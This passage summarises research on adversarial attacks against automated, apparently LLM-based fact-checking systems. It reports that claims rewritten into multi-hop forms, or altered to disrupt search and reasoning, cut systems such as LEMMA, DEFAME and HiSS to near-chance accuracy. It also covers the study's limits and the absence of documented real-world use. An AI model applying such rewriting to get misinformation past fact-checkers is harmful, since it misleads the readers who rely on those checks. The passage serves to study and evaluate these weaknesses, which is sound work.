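The claims are almost evenly divided between true and false, so guessing would get about half of them right. LEMMA and DEFAME did little better than that on the rewritten versions. Older attacks that misspell words or swap characters succeeded at most 12.1% of the time. HiSS lost almost 16 points even though it splits claims into parts before checking them.

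One of the attack's three groups of changes turns simple claims into multi-hop ones, while the others aim to disrupt the search or the model's reasoning. The paper doesn't report results for each group, so it is unknown how much of the effect came from added complexity. The rewrites were also refined over several rounds against a stand-in fact-checker, so the success rates don't apply to ordinary compound claims. The final count included some rewrites that were less similar to the original, after people had confirmed that the factual intent was the same.

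The stand-in was right on 90.5% of the original claims, partly because its web search could often find the published fact-checks. Its accuracy would probably be lower on new misinformation, which has no fact-check to find.

The attack makes real claims more like HoVer's, which suggests that hidden names could become a practical problem even if they are uncommon in misinformation now. But a claim also has to persuade people, and although a post about "the Speaker's husband" would still be easy to understand, one with four layers of description would probably attract few readers.

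*DECEIVE-AFC* tested its attacks only in controlled experiments. Neither it nor Glockner and colleagues document a case of anyone deliberately using compound claims against a fact-checker in public use, though Glockner and colleagues warn that malicious actors may design claims to exploit a system's weaknesses. Such a case would be hard to identify, because a misleading compound claim looks the same whether its author meant to fool software or readers. The Pelosi post seems to have been aimed at readers, and Facebook's system for combating misinformation flagged it for review. The closest evidence from a public tool comes from *Are Fact-Checking Tools Reliable?*, which found that different descriptions of the same issue could produce different results in Google Fact Check, with no attacker involved.
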